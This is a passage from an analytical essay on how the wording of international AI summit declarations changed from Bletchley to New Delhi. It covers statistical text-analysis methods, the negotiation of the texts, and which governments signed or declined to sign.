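In November 2026, governments issued another text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). Despite its name, it did not come out of the 2025 Paris summit. The signatories describe the risks and opportunities of frontier models as "inherently global", much as the Bletchley Declaration described AI risks as "inherently international". According to *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026), governments, researchers and large AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models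 for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents.

Governments were therefore still interested in the subject of the Seoul promise, but they missed its deadline. In September 2026, more than two years after Seoul, 21 of them were still asking for a system based on thresholds that states would have to agree on. Nothing in the summit declarations of 2025 and 2026 indicates that this work was unfinished.

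### The New Delhi initiatives after the summit

The New Delhi initiatives are harder to judge because the declaration sets no dates or targets for them. The Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of examples of AI in use, has made visible progress. Singh and colleagues reported in April 2026 that its entries follow a standard format and record the money, technology and staff each project needed. One entry covers Adalat AI, a system for Indian courtrooms that is now being tested in Africa.

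The same essay warns that without permanent management and stable funding, the collection will become an unreliable archive. It also calls for the collection to include failed projects. Contributors to the Commons wrote the essay, so their concern about the collection's future carries more weight than their praise. It is unclear how far this and the other initiatives had progressed by late 2026. The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI had 25 endorsers by April, but an endorsement doesn't show that anybody has gained access to computing power or data.

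The voluntary principles on resilient and efficient AI can be read as a commitment or only as guidance. Adarsh Ranjan, writing in the collection by Singh and colleagues, calls them an international commitment to a standard and notes that India signed up to them. In the declaration, participants only recognise that the principles "would guide us". India's own rules still fell short of the principles in April 2026. Ranjan reports that developers could build a data centre there without a comprehensive environmental impact assessment, and that the government's 2023 efficiency benchmarks carried no penalties. The summit's host was therefore not yet doing much to follow the principles, although it had broken no commitment if they are only guidance.

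### Did the subject change, or the strength?

DFRLab criticised the New Delhi declaration for lacking specific commitments on enforceable safety standards and shared research, but added that the earlier summits were not designed to produce binding standards either. The Bletchley governments accepted no legal duties, set no dates for action and gave nobody the job of checking, so the change from "resolve" in 2023 to "take note" in 2026 does not mean that governments abandoned firm duties they had once accepted.

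Abbott and colleagues treat a rule's content and its legal strength as separate properties, a distinction that is also useful for the summit commitments. Their content changed more clearly than their legal strength. All five Bletchley commitments concern AI safety or risk at least in part. In the Seoul ministers' statement, four of the 16 commitments do, while nine are in the chapters on innovation and inclusivity. Neither of the two Paris commitments concerns the dangers of the most capable models, although one covers risks to information integrity. Neither of the New Delhi commitments is about risk.

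The ministers at Seoul made almost as many safety promises as the Bletchley governments had, and one of those promises was more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. They also made many promises on other subjects. The change at Seoul is therefore better described as an addition of new subjects than as the retreat from safety that came in Paris.

The evidence that promises became weaker is more mixed. Commitments were about half as frequent in Paris and New Delhi as at Bletchley, and governments increasingly described initiatives that they took no responsibility for. However, those initiatives were more concrete than the Bletchley promises, and the biggest drop in frequency depends on treating Seoul's unusually long list of promises as typical.

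An analyst would need promises about the same topic from different summits to show that governments became less willing to bind themselves, rather than that they turned to other topics. The declarations contain very few such promises. On research networks for AI safety, the verb weakened from "resolve" in 2023 to "strive" in 2024. On scientific evidence about risk, the ministers at Seoul used "resolve", as the Bletchley governments had for research. No summit declaration after Seoul contains a promise about frontier safety to compare with these.

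## What statistical methods can add with four short texts

"Risk" occurs 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration and never in the New Delhi declaration, while innovation words occur twice in the first and four times in the second. The drop in "risk" is large, but the rise in innovation words may only be the kind of difference that any two texts of this length would show. Linguists have a standard test for whether a difference in word counts is larger than that. Political scientists also have methods that place texts on a scale or sort their contents into topics, but they developed most of these for much larger collections.

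### The log-likelihood test

The test assumes that a word is equally common in both texts and works out how often it should then occur in each. If a word occurs *a* times in a text of N1 words and *b* times in a text of N2 words, the expected counts are:

E1 = N1 × (a + b) ÷ (N1 + N2)

E2 = N2 × (a + b) ÷ (N1 + N2)

The statistic G2 measures how far the real counts are from the expected ones:

G2 = 2 × [a × ln(a ÷ E1) + b × ln(b ÷ E2)]

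Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a count of zero contributes nothing. The formula includes the lengths of the texts, so it uses raw counts instead of rates. If the assumption is true, G2 will exceed 3.84 in about 5% of comparisons, and researchers conventionally call a difference above that threshold statistically significant.

The Bletchley Declaration has 1,135 words and the New Delhi declaration 891, so if both used "risk" at the same rate, Bletchley would have 56% of the 18 mentions, or 10.08. G2 is then 2 × 18 × ln(18 ÷ 10.08), which is about 20.9. The table gives the same calculation for the other word lists, using the earlier hand counts.

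| Word list | Bletchley count (expected) | New Delhi count (expected) | G2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 18 (10.1) | 0 (7.9) | 20.9 |
| Safe, safety | 15 (8.4) | 0 (6.6) | 17.4 |
| Frontier | 8 (4.5) | 0 (3.5) | 9.3 |
| "Inclusi" | 6 (3.4) | 0 (2.6) | 7.0 |
| Innovation, innovative | 2 (3.4) | 4 (2.6) | 1.3 |
| Access words | 1 (7.3) | 12 (5.7) | 13.8 |
| Words from IndiaAI's note | 7 (7.8) | 7 (6.2) | 0.2 |

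The test distinguishes cases that look alike in a table of rates. "Risk" and "inclusive" both fall to zero, but the disappearance of a word that occurred only six times is much weaker evidence. The result for "innovation" is far below the threshold, and including the New Delhi section heading that contains the word raises it only to 2.1. This comparison therefore doesn't support the claim that governments wrote more about innovation.

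Some of the smaller changes also look less certain. The fall in safety words between Bletchley and Paris has a G2 of only 1.4. The fall in "risk" between Bletchley and Seoul is significant with the leaders' declaration (G2 of 3.9, just above the threshold) but not with the ministers' statement (G2 of 0.4).

The test can't be used to judge whether a word list is any good. Of the three lists related to inclusion, one shows a significant fall, one a significant rise and one no change. The result for access words is also inflated, because they were chosen after reading the texts and a 5% threshold makes sense only for words chosen beforehand.

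The 3.84 cutoff is also less reliable with small counts, because it is based on an approximation that works best with larger numbers. For "inclusive", the approximation gives a probability of less than 1% that chance alone would produce a split this uneven. An exact calculation, which treats each of the six occurrences as falling in one text or the other at random, gives about 4%.

### What the threshold assumes

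Both calculations treat each word as an independent draw, but the words in a declaration depend on one another. Drafters who devote a paragraph to frontier risk will use "frontier" and "risk" several times, and the words in a set phrase such as "safety, innovation and inclusivity" appear together.

*Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) shows how badly the log-likelihood test can mislead when a word is unevenly spread across texts. The paper compares fiction by men and women in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English. The name "Matilda" occurs 408 times in the men's texts and 169 times in the women's, a difference that is overwhelming by the log-likelihood test. But only five of the 409 texts contain the name, and all 408 of the men's uses come from one text. Four other tests, which take this uneven spread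 into account, found no significant difference.

We can roughly allow for this in the summit texts by assuming that mentions tend to come in clusters of three, so that 18 mentions count as only six independent ones. Every G2 value then falls to a third of its original size. "Risk" (7.0), safety words (5.8) and access words (4.6) still pass the threshold, but "frontier" (3.1) and "inclusive" (2.3) fall below it. The cluster size is a guess, but the results for "risk" and "safety" seem more robust than those for "frontier" and "inclusive".

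Lijffijt and colleagues recommend tests that treat each text, rather than each word, as one observation. These tests need several texts on each side of a comparison, and each summit here has only one. Grouping the summits into pairs doesn't help much. The Bletchley and Seoul declarations both use safety words at a higher rate than those from Paris and New Delhi, but two of the six ways to assign four texts to two pairs would separate them this completely, in one direction or the other. A rank-based test therefore gives a p-value of one in three, the lowest possible with four texts.

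Another objection is that researchers use significance tests to generalise from a sample to its population, but these four declarations are already the whole population of general summit texts, except for the second Seoul text. The New Delhi declaration does not mention risk, and a test result would not change that.

The test doesn't show whether another week of drafting would have changed the result. That is a reasonable question, since each declaration is only one of many that the same governments could have agreed on. But the answer depends on how much those possible drafts would differ, and word counts from the final text contain no information about that.

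Kilgarriff, a linguist who studied large text collections, rejected significance testing because it only disproves the idea that language is random, which nobody believes. He suggested using ratios of rates instead, adding one to each rate to avoid dividing by zero. With rates per 1,000 words, the ratio of Bletchley to New Delhi is about 17 for "risk", 6 for "inclusive" and 0.5 for innovation words. The added one is arbitrary and strongly affects the ratio when a count is zero, but the ratio is easy to understand and isn't presented as a probability.

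The log-likelihood statistic is still useful for finding words that nobody thought to put on a list. In *Comparing Corpora using Frequency Profiling*, Rayson and Garside calculated it for every item in two collections, ranked the items and read the highest ones in context, without using a threshold. In one application, they compared 103 pages of field notes from an air traffic control centre with 2.3 million words of ordinary spoken English. A category called "general objects" ranked third, which led them to the small cardboard strips that controllers use to track aircraft. Another category, science and technology, ranked high only because the software mistook an interviewee's initials, PH, for the measure of acidity.

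An analyst could rank all the words in the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations in the same way. "Voluntary" and "non-binding" would probably rank near the top alongside "risk", revealing the change in how governments described their promises. But a careful reader would notice the same words, since each text takes a few minutes to read.

### Placing texts on a scale

Wordscores, a popular method in political science, uses reference texts whose positions the analyst fixes in advance. For the summits, one could give Bletchley a score of +1 and New Delhi −1. Each word then gets a score based on its rates in the two references:

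word score = (rate at Bletchley − rate in New Delhi) ÷ (rate at Bletchley + rate in New Delhi)

"Risk" scores +1 because, of the two reference texts, it occurs only in the Bletchley declaration. Innovation words score about −0.4. The score for the Seoul or Paris text is the average score of its words, counting every repetition and ignoring words that appear in neither reference text.

Applying this method to the declarations would give Seoul and Paris one score each, and both might well fall between +1 and −1. However, many words in a 1,000-word text occur only once, and each of these that is missing from the other reference text gets the most extreme score possible. The method would also treat differences in spelling as differences in policy. "Recognise" would pull a text towards Bletchley and "recognize" towards New Delhi, and the Seoul leaders' declaration uses both.

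Wordfish, which Slapin and Proksch introduced in 2008, needs no reference texts. It models the expected count of each word in each text as:

expected count = exp(text length effect + word frequency effect + word weight × text position)

The software finds the single scale that best explains the differences in vocabulary, and the analyst decides afterwards what the scale means. To do this, it estimates the position of each text together with how common each word is and how strongly the word separates the texts. With four texts, each word provides only four counts for these estimates, most of them zero or one. The main difference the software finds could easily be one of format, since the New Delhi declaration consists of 19 short paragraphs that introduce named initiatives.

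Scaling methods have produced more useful results with speeches at the United Nations. Every September, governments speak in the UN General Debate on whatever they consider important. In *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data*, Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov (2017) collected 7,314 of these speeches from 1970 to 2014. They used Wordscores to place the 2014 speeches on a scale between the United States and Russia, after removing words that were too rare across the collection. A similar rule that kept only words found in at least three texts would remove "frontier" from the four declarations, because it occurs in only two.

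They also used correspondence analysis, which finds several scales at once, to help explain which countries had agreed not to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court. Countries whose speeches emphasised security and terrorism were more likely to have signed such an agreement. The researchers presented this as an illustration that needed further work, but it shows how a measure taken from speeches can be checked against what governments did.

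The 193 speeches in 2014 averaged about 1,450 words, not much more than the Bletchley Declaration. With that many speeches, the software could detect which words varied together from country to country. The summit texts are not unusually short for these methods, but there are far too few of them.

### Topic models

A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. It represents each topic as a list of word probabilities and each document as a mixture of topics. In one topic, for example, "trade" and "debt" might be likely and "missile" unlikely. The analyst chooses the number of topics and names each one after reading its most likely words.

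In *What Drives the International Development Agenda?*, Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov (2017) used the same UN speeches, extended to 2016. They tried models with between 3 and 50 topics and chose one with 16, two of which were about development. One centred on trade, growth and debt, and the other on climate, education, health and women. A search for the word "development" would have mixed them together. The poorest countries discussed both topics more than other developing countries did. Countries in civil conflict gave less space to the second topic but not to the first.

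Not every topic made sense. One consisted of general words such as "problem" and "solution", and the researchers could only tentatively connect another with the Commonwealth. The results are more convincing where they match known history. *DTECT* (2025) applied its topic tool to the same debates and found that "globalization" peaked in 2000 and that language about the end of the Cold War was prominent in 1992.

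Four documents are too few for any of these methods. *Understanding the Limiting Factors of Topic Modeling via Posterior Contraction Analysis* (Tang, Meng and colleagues, 2014) concludes from proofs and simulations that a small number of documents can't guarantee correct topics, however long the documents are. Part of the paper's limit on the error depends on √(ln D ÷ D), where D is the number of documents. This is about 0.59 for four documents and 0.035 for the 7,314 UN speeches.

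Treating each paragraph as a document would raise the number of documents from four to 44, but they would average only 80 words. Tang and colleagues found that topic models also perform badly on very short documents. Paragraphs from the same declaration share drafters and set phrases, so the resulting topics might only reflect which summit each paragraph came from.

Splitting a text into sentences works better when the text is long. In *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) used a topic model to group the sentences of 13 international documents on AI governance, including the EU's AI Act, treating each document separately. Two experts labelled the topics, and a legal researcher coded six of the documents by hand. In the EU documents, the topics moved from ethical principles towards enforcement and compliance. A law like the AI Act has far more sentences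 to group than a summit declaration, but the researchers still relied on experts to interpret the results.

### Language models as coders

Large language models don't have this problem because they can label a single passage. The researcher gives the model a passage and a codebook that defines each category, then asks which category applies. For the summit declarations, the researcher could ask whether a passage is a commitment and how strong its verb is.

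Recent language models code texts about as reliably as trained people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) repeated coding tasks from 14 political science studies, using 100 texts from each. Thirteen models and three people coded the texts with the same instructions. Except for one older model, the models agreed with the people about as often as the people agreed with each other. The texts that the models disagreed on were mostly the same ones that the people disagreed on, and clearer instructions reduced disagreement in both groups. The human coders were the researchers themselves, who had written most of the instructions with help from one of the models. This could have raised agreement, but they got similar results with the original codebooks of three studies.

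Good labels can still lead to wrong conclusions. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, used 18 models to produce 13 million labels for 37 tasks, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with them. Even with the best models, about 31% of the conclusions differed from those based on human labels. Errors were most common when a result was close to the significance threshold, because a few changed labels could move it across.

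Their results on wording are more worrying for a contested subject like the summits. A researcher who chose among the models and a handful of rephrased instructions could produce a false effect in 94% of the cases where none existed. Yet the choice of instructions explained less than 1% of the variation in accidental errors. Both can be true because no phrasing was reliably better, but having several to choose from made it easy to pick a convenient answer. The models they tested are now old, and nobody has shown whether the models of late 2026 leave researchers less room to do this.

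Sensitivity to wording also depends on the task. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), a model that rated the accuracy of political claims was right only about 30% of the time, but it gave similar answers however the researchers phrased the request. Getting the same label from ten versions of an instruction is therefore not evidence that the label is correct.

A model may also ignore the definition it receives. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this by attaching definitions to the wrong category names. On sentences from party manifestos, a small open model followed the new definition only 3% of the time and used the name's usual meaning 30%. Most of its other answers matched neither. Extra training on human-coded examples made the models more accurate on the normal task but mostly no better at following a changed definition.

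These were small models, and newer ones may follow definitions better. The problem could still arise here because the summit coding scheme defines "commitment" more narrowly than everyday English does. An analyst can check for it by replacing the category's name with a neutral label such as "category A" and seeing whether the answers change.

Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, use the same check but argue that errors often come from the codebook. One of their examples is a scheme for coding what politicians said about the outcomes of European Council summits, such as whether they claimed credit or shifted blame. The original team reached an agreement score of 0.78, on a scale like kappa's, after several rounds of training. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43, which suggests that some of the rules existed only in the original team's discussions.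 Tai and Li rewrote unclear rules after examining one set of statements and confirmed on 321 others that the targeted errors had fallen, but a study of only four declarations has no second set on which to test revised rules.

Because the summit declarations are so short, a language model is more useful as a second coder than as a way to save time. It could independently code the commitments, which only one person has coded. Using several models and several versions of the instructions would be better still, provided that the analyst reports the results of every combination. People should discuss the passages on which the models disagree, such as the ministers' "role to establish frameworks for managing risks". However, the models were probably trained on commentary about the summits, which may bias them towards finding safety in the first text and innovation in the last. Removing names and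 dates from the passages would reduce this risk.

### Larger collections

The UN General Debate is the most promising source for the harder methods. The debates of 2023 to 2026 cover the same period as the summits and would provide more than 750 speeches if attendance matched that of 2014. AI was a rare topic there until recently. According to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), about 39 speeches mentioned it in 2023, compared with two mentions in 2017.

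Thirty-nine passages are too few for a topic model, but a model of the full speeches could show which other subjects, such as security or development, governments connect with AI. Comparing each country's speeches over time would also answer the main objection to the log-likelihood test, because each speech would count as one observation. It would also separate changes within countries from changes of summit host. National speeches can show differences that joint decisions hide. *Disunited Nations?* (2018) gives the example of Greece and Turkey in 1974, whose disagreement was obvious in their speeches but less so in their votes.

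Leaders' and ministers' speeches at the four summits would be closer to the subject, though someone would have to collect and translate them. The collection could still be too small and varied for topic models. Iluobe and Selvan (2026) decided against topic models for that reason in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, and instead read and coded by hand 35 speeches, press releases and other statements on AI by African governments and the African Union.

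They did the same for the AI strategies of 13 African countries and the African Union. All 14 strategies put a high emphasis on development, but their attention to safety ranged from low in six to high in two. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety, while its speeches scored low. An analyst who used strategies for one year and speeches for another could therefore mistake a difference between document types for a change in priorities.

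National strategies are long enough to divide into sections. Golpayegani and colleagues cite an earlier study that used topic models on 12 of them to map government priorities. But most governments publish a new strategy only every few years, so these documents are better suited to comparing countries than to following the agenda from one summit to the next.

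## How negotiation shapes the wording

Governments negotiate the wording of summit declarations, so the final text isn't always what any one of them would have chosen. When other delegations object to parts of the host's draft, the host can cut the disputed words, soften them or make them vaguer. A declaration that many governments endorse may therefore contain only what all of them were willing to accept.

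### From draft to declaration

Diplomats and experts usually spend weeks on the final text of an international conference, as the news site Worldcrunch explained after the Paris summit. They put passages they can't agree on in square brackets and leave them for heads of government to settle.

The European Union's papers show part of how the Paris statement was negotiated. On 2 December 2024, member states authorised the European Commission to negotiate, and in January the Commission invited their written comments on its drafts. According to the Council of the European Union, the final version reflected their feedback. The Council's note doesn't include the January drafts, so outsiders can't see what member states asked for or which requests succeeded.

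All the member states voted for the final version, but Italy attached a statement. The Council of the European Union recorded on 7 February that Italy would decide later whether to join the summit's platform for public interest AI, because too few details were available. Because only unnamed "founding members" had launched the platform, Italy could endorse the summit statement without joining. Treating the list of endorsers as a list of the platform's supporters would therefore wrongly include Italy.

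Endorsement shows that a government preferred signing to staying out, but it is little evidence of what the government thought of any particular sentence. For example, a government that worries about frontier AI may still sign a declaration that doesn't address the subject, because refusing would annoy the host without making anyone safer.

The number of governments also matters. Suppose that a single objection is enough to remove a phrase, and that each government has the same small chance of objecting, independently of the others. Then:

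chance that the phrase survives = (1 − chance of one government objecting)^(number of governments)

If each government independently has a 2% chance of objecting to a phrase, and a single objection removes it, the phrase has a 57% chance of surviving among the 28 countries at Bletchley, but only a 16% chance among the 90 that endorsed the New Delhi text. Declarations could therefore have become blander as the summits grew, even if no government changed its position.

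Real negotiations are less strict than this. EU members coordinate their positions, many governments don't bother to object, and a host can ignore an objection and accept the loss of a signatory. The number of signatories also doesn't alone determine how specific a declaration is. At Seoul, the leaders of ten countries named no particular risk, but the next day ministers from 27 countries described several in detail.

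### Why two governments refused the Paris text

In Paris, France kept wording in the final statement that the United States disliked, and the United States did not sign. A report from The Times, reposted by Storyfa, quoted three phrases from the statement: AI should be "open, inclusive, transparent" and ethical, it should be "sustainable for people and the planet", and governments should take "international frameworks" into account. According to the report, the US had pushed to remove such language.

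All three phrases were already in the version that the Council of the European Union sent to delegations on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit. That version also matches the final statement on every word list used in the earlier counts. Any American pressure in the last few days therefore had no visible effect on these themes, though earlier pressure could have affected the January drafts.

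The American government did not immediately explain its refusal to sign, according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. The nearest thing to an official explanation is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) reports that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, quoted his warning that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

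Neither remark identifies a sentence that the United States could not accept, and the word "regulation" doesn't occur in the version of 7 February. The most specific account of the American objections is second-hand. Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in *France's AI Action Summit* that the Americans reportedly disliked the focus on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and environmental challenges.

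The British government gave a fuller explanation for not signing. In LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*, a spokesman for the prime minister said the statement did not offer "enough practical clarity on global governance" or deal sufficiently with harder questions about national security. Lord Vallance, a minister, gave Parliament the same two reasons two weeks later (Vallance (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*). Another minister, Twycross (2025), repeated them in a letter that July, adding that Britain had agreed with much of the text and had signed separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity. Britain therefore objected to what the statement left out, rather than to sustainability.

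This may be why Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Britain wanted the statement to say more about national security and didn't get it, so content analysis of the wording can't detect that preference.

Some observers suspected that Britain was simply responding to American concerns about the wording. LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025) mentioned earlier reports that Britain would stay out after the United States had raised those concerns. The prime minister's office denied this, and LBC quoted its spokesman as saying, "This isn't about the US."

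Britain's later behaviour makes its official reasons for refusing the Paris text harder to accept as a full explanation. The Paris version of 7 February uses "governance" five times and describes plans for a UN dialogue and a scientific panel. The New Delhi declaration, which Britain endorsed a year later, doesn't use the word. It has half a sentence on "security aspects" and nothing on national security. If Britain had applied its 2025 objections consistently, it would have had at least as much reason to refuse the 2026 text.

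Britain may have preferred a declaration that left out governance to one that it thought covered it unclearly, or it may have lowered its expectations. It also made the same choice as the United States both times, which fits the suspicion that it followed the American lead, but two occasions are too few to show this.

### A text that the United States could sign

The objections Caroli reported are a useful test because they date from before the New Delhi summit, so nobody could have picked them to suit the wording of its declaration. The table compares hand counts of related words in the Paris version of 7 February and in the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, leaving out titles and footnotes.

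| Reported objection | Words counted | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateralism | "Multilateral", "United Nations", "UN" | 3 | 0 |
| Inclusivity | "Inclusi" | 4 | 0 |
| Diversity | "Diversity" | 2 | 0 |
| Environmental challenges | "Environment", "sustainab" | 6 | 0 |

All of this vocabulary is gone from the New Delhi declaration, but much of the subject matter remains. The declaration has a part on energy-efficient AI and several passages on wider access. It does not mention the UN, however. The closest it comes is a phrase about "existing international and other initiatives".

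We would expect this pattern if the drafters wanted a text that the United States would sign, and it did sign. But the counts can't show that the Americans asked for any changes. The Indian drafters had seen the United States decline to sign the Paris declaration, and could have avoided the same words without being told. Another government could have objected to them, and some might have been missing from a short, practical text anyway. Six of the 15 Paris matches are also for general words such as "sustainable" and "environment", and some of those aren't about the environment ("sustainable growth", for example).

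The US signed the New Delhi declaration without softening its position on international rules. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, said in New Delhi that his government totally rejected global governance of AI (Free Malaysia Today). The declaration didn't mention global governance, which suggests that wording mattered too, although Worldcrunch had argued after Paris that the real problem was the Trump administration's worldview, not the language of the statement.

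Brookings offers a related explanation, that the references to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks may have reassured the United States, which opposes binding international rules but is open to looser cooperation. The Paris statement was no more binding, so if this is right, the repeated emphasis helped. The United States may also have had reasons unrelated to the text. It signed a separate declaration on AI with India on 20 February, and refusing to sign the summit declaration that week would have embarrassed India.

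India had a strong interest in a long list of signatories, which gave it a reason to drop any word that might stop a country from signing. At a press conference on 20 February, the IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said that more than 70 had signed, compared with about 60 in Paris, and that he expected over 80 by the next day, according to Digital Watch's *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). "We are just trying to maximize the number," he said in Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*. The declaration was still unpublished on Saturday afternoon, a day later than expected.

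By then, however, the wording had long been settled. The draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 10 February is almost identical to the published text. In the body, the published version omits a placeholder for the number of countries, changes the spelling or grammar of three words, and adds a comma. The last day's delay gave India time to collect signatures but did not change the substance.

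The same omissions can please one government and put off another. In CircleID's *AI*, an opinion piece written the week after the summit, the public policy specialist James Görgen claimed that Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, was reluctant to sign because the text did not mention multilateralism or the UN. Görgen says Brazil endorsed it at the last minute, but gives no source for this. If his account is right, Brazil's endorsement is not evidence that it wanted the UN left out.

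### How "safe" and "inclusion" disappeared

The working group names "Safe and Trusted AI" and "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" became the headings "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Access for Social Empowerment" in the declaration, and the planned AI Safety Commons became the Trusted AI Commons. Only one word changed in each heading, which looks more like an edit to meet an objection than a new approach to the subject.

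The consultancy DGA Group writes in *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) that some provisions "appear to have been softened under external pressure". Its two examples are the renaming of the Commons, which it says happened during the negotiations, and the absence of "inclusivity", a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech at the summit.

DGA Group does not name the government or company that applied the pressure, or explain how it knows. No first-hand account or news report has come to light identifying who asked for either change. The firm advises clients on government relations and may have well-placed contacts, but readers can't check them. Its use of "appear" also suggests that the claim is partly inferred from the text.

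US pressure is an obvious possible explanation for the wording, and the evidence is stronger for "inclusion" than for "safe". The reported American objections in Paris included inclusivity but not safety. Vance did dismiss safety as a topic there, but Brookings points out that US government guidance to federal agencies two months later still called for AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient", so Washington evidently accepted the word in some contexts.

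In Singh and colleagues' collection, Bharadwaj gives a different impression of India's role, presenting the Safety Commons as a sign of India's continued commitment to AI safety "despite not pushing for its inclusion in the summit declaration". This suggests that India chose the omission, or at least didn't resist it. The two accounts can both be true if another government objected to the word and India saw no reason to insist on it.

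India is unlikely to have removed the words because it disliked them. At the press conference, Vaishnaw promised a "new level of safety" in the next phase of India's national AI programme (Digital Watch). Five months later, an Indian minister told a UN meeting that the country wanted AI to be both safe and inclusive (IANS). India could still have removed the words to pre-empt complaints.

Earlier drafts would help to distinguish these possibilities. A Council paper of 15 January 2026, listed in the Austrian Parliament's *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions* (2026), gave notice that the Commission wanted to join talks on the declaration. The draft of 10 February is labelled "revised", so at least one version came before it. If that version contained "safe" and "inclusive", the words were removed during the negotiations; otherwise, India had left them out from the start. Only the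 delegations' comments would show who objected, and governments rarely publish those.

The dates of the renaming don't settle the matter either. The working group still had its old name two days before the revised draft, but diplomats may have changed the name in the declaration weeks earlier without renaming the group itself.

India's summary of the declaration also differs from the text. News On AIR reported the message that benefits "must be equitably shared", which The National (2026), a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, attributed to the Indian government. The declaration's signatories wrote only that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity".

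In the Indian summary, "equitably" adds a standard of fairness that the signatories did not adopt, and "must" turns a belief about when AI works best into a demand. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) quoted the sentence accurately. An analyst who coded the Indian summary instead of the declaration would attribute to 90 countries a position on fairness that only the host had expressed.

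Without an earlier draft that includes "equitably", there is no evidence that anyone removed the word. The draft of 10 February already lacked it. The summary may reflect what India wanted before others objected, but press offices often paraphrase loosely.

### Whether new signatories explain the change

The declarations could also have changed because different countries signed them. If the governments that cared most about safety had dropped out, safety terms would have become rarer without any government changing its priorities. Researchers can check this using the published lists of signatories.

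Of the 28 countries on Bletchley's original list, 26 also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did the EU. Only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing, and their absence doesn't show that they refused to endorse it. The table groups the 90 countries on the New Delhi list by their connection to the Bletchley text.

| Connection to the Bletchley Declaration | Countries |
|---|---|
| On the original list | 26 |
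| Joined in October 2024 (New Zealand) | 1 |
| Represented only through the EU | 21 |
| No connection | 42 |

Of the 90 countries on the list, 42 had not endorsed the Bletchley text in any form. Most of these are in Africa, Asia and Latin America, though they also include Russia and Norway. Counting every country that was not at Bletchley would overstate the number of newcomers at 64, because 21 of those are EU members whose governments had approved the EU's endorsement in 2023, and New Zealand joined later.

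Nearly all the governments that had warned of catastrophic harm at Bletchley in 2023 were represented again in 2026, so the later declaration was not the work of a different group. They accepted a text without the words "risk" or "safety". Whatever they thought about the danger, none of the 26 refused to sign unless the text mentioned it.

The newcomers could still have influenced the wording. Countries with little AI industry of their own had good reason to prefer a declaration about access, and India had good reason to write one they would sign. They could have objected to a draft, or India could have anticipated their preferences when writing it. Countries that joined after India published the text could not have influenced it.

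The lists also record countries, not the governments in power, so a country can appear on both even if its government has changed. Britain signed at Bletchley under Rishi Sunak's Conservatives and in New Delhi under Keir Starmer's Labour government. The United States signed first under Joe Biden and then under Donald Trump.

A government can sign a text that omits a subject and still care about that subject. Finland endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, and in September its president's website carried the appeal for control of frontier AI models.

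The rate of risk words fell modestly between the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement, which have nearly the same signatories. It fell much further in Paris, where 58 countries signed, and to zero in New Delhi, where 90 did. This is consistent with larger groups agreeing on weaker language. But the host also changed each time, and a new American administration took office three weeks before the Paris summit, so this comparison can't separate the effect of group size from that of politics.

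The September appeal fits the same pattern, since 21 countries and the European Commission agreed on much more demanding language than the 90 in New Delhi did. But those governments joined because they already wanted stronger controls, so a random group of 21 would probably not have produced the same text.

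## From wording to what governments prioritise

Commentators who conclude from the declarations that governments now care less about safety are relying on an argument they rarely spell out:

1. A summit text reflects its signatories' agenda, meaning the subjects they want to work on together.
2. That agenda reflects their priorities, meaning the things they will pay for, legislate for or make concessions to get.
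3. A change of words between two summits is therefore a change of priorities.

The conclusion also assumes that the declarations reflect priorities in the same way from one summit to the next. If they were all biased in the same way, comparing them could still show a change in priorities. But between Bletchley and New Delhi, the host changed, the number of countries more than tripled, and drafters came to prefer different words. A comparison could therefore mislead even if each text roughly reflected priorities at the time.

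### Why wording might reveal priorities

Governments argue over wording, so it evidently matters to them. The United States and Britain accepted awkward publicity rather than sign the Paris text, which would be hard to explain if they thought the wording didn't matter. A statement is better evidence of what a government wants when making or refusing it has a downside for that government.

Negotiators can also reuse a declaration's phrases after the summit. South African researchers expect negotiators at the African Union, the UN and the World Trade Organization to draw on the 2025 Johannesburg declaration of the G20, a group of large economies (IEJ, *Leaders’ Declaration Analysis Report*, 2026). An official who gets a phrase into one declaration can present it in the next negotiation as something governments have already accepted, so getting it in is worth some effort.

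Some wording comes straight from national policy. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how the British government adopted "pro-innovation" as its label for digital regulation in July 2021 and applied it to AI a year later. By the time the term appeared in the Bletchley Declaration, Britain had followed that approach at home for about two years. The term is therefore good evidence of the host's priorities, but much weaker evidence of the priorities of the other 27 countries, which accepted Britain's wording.

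### Why it might not

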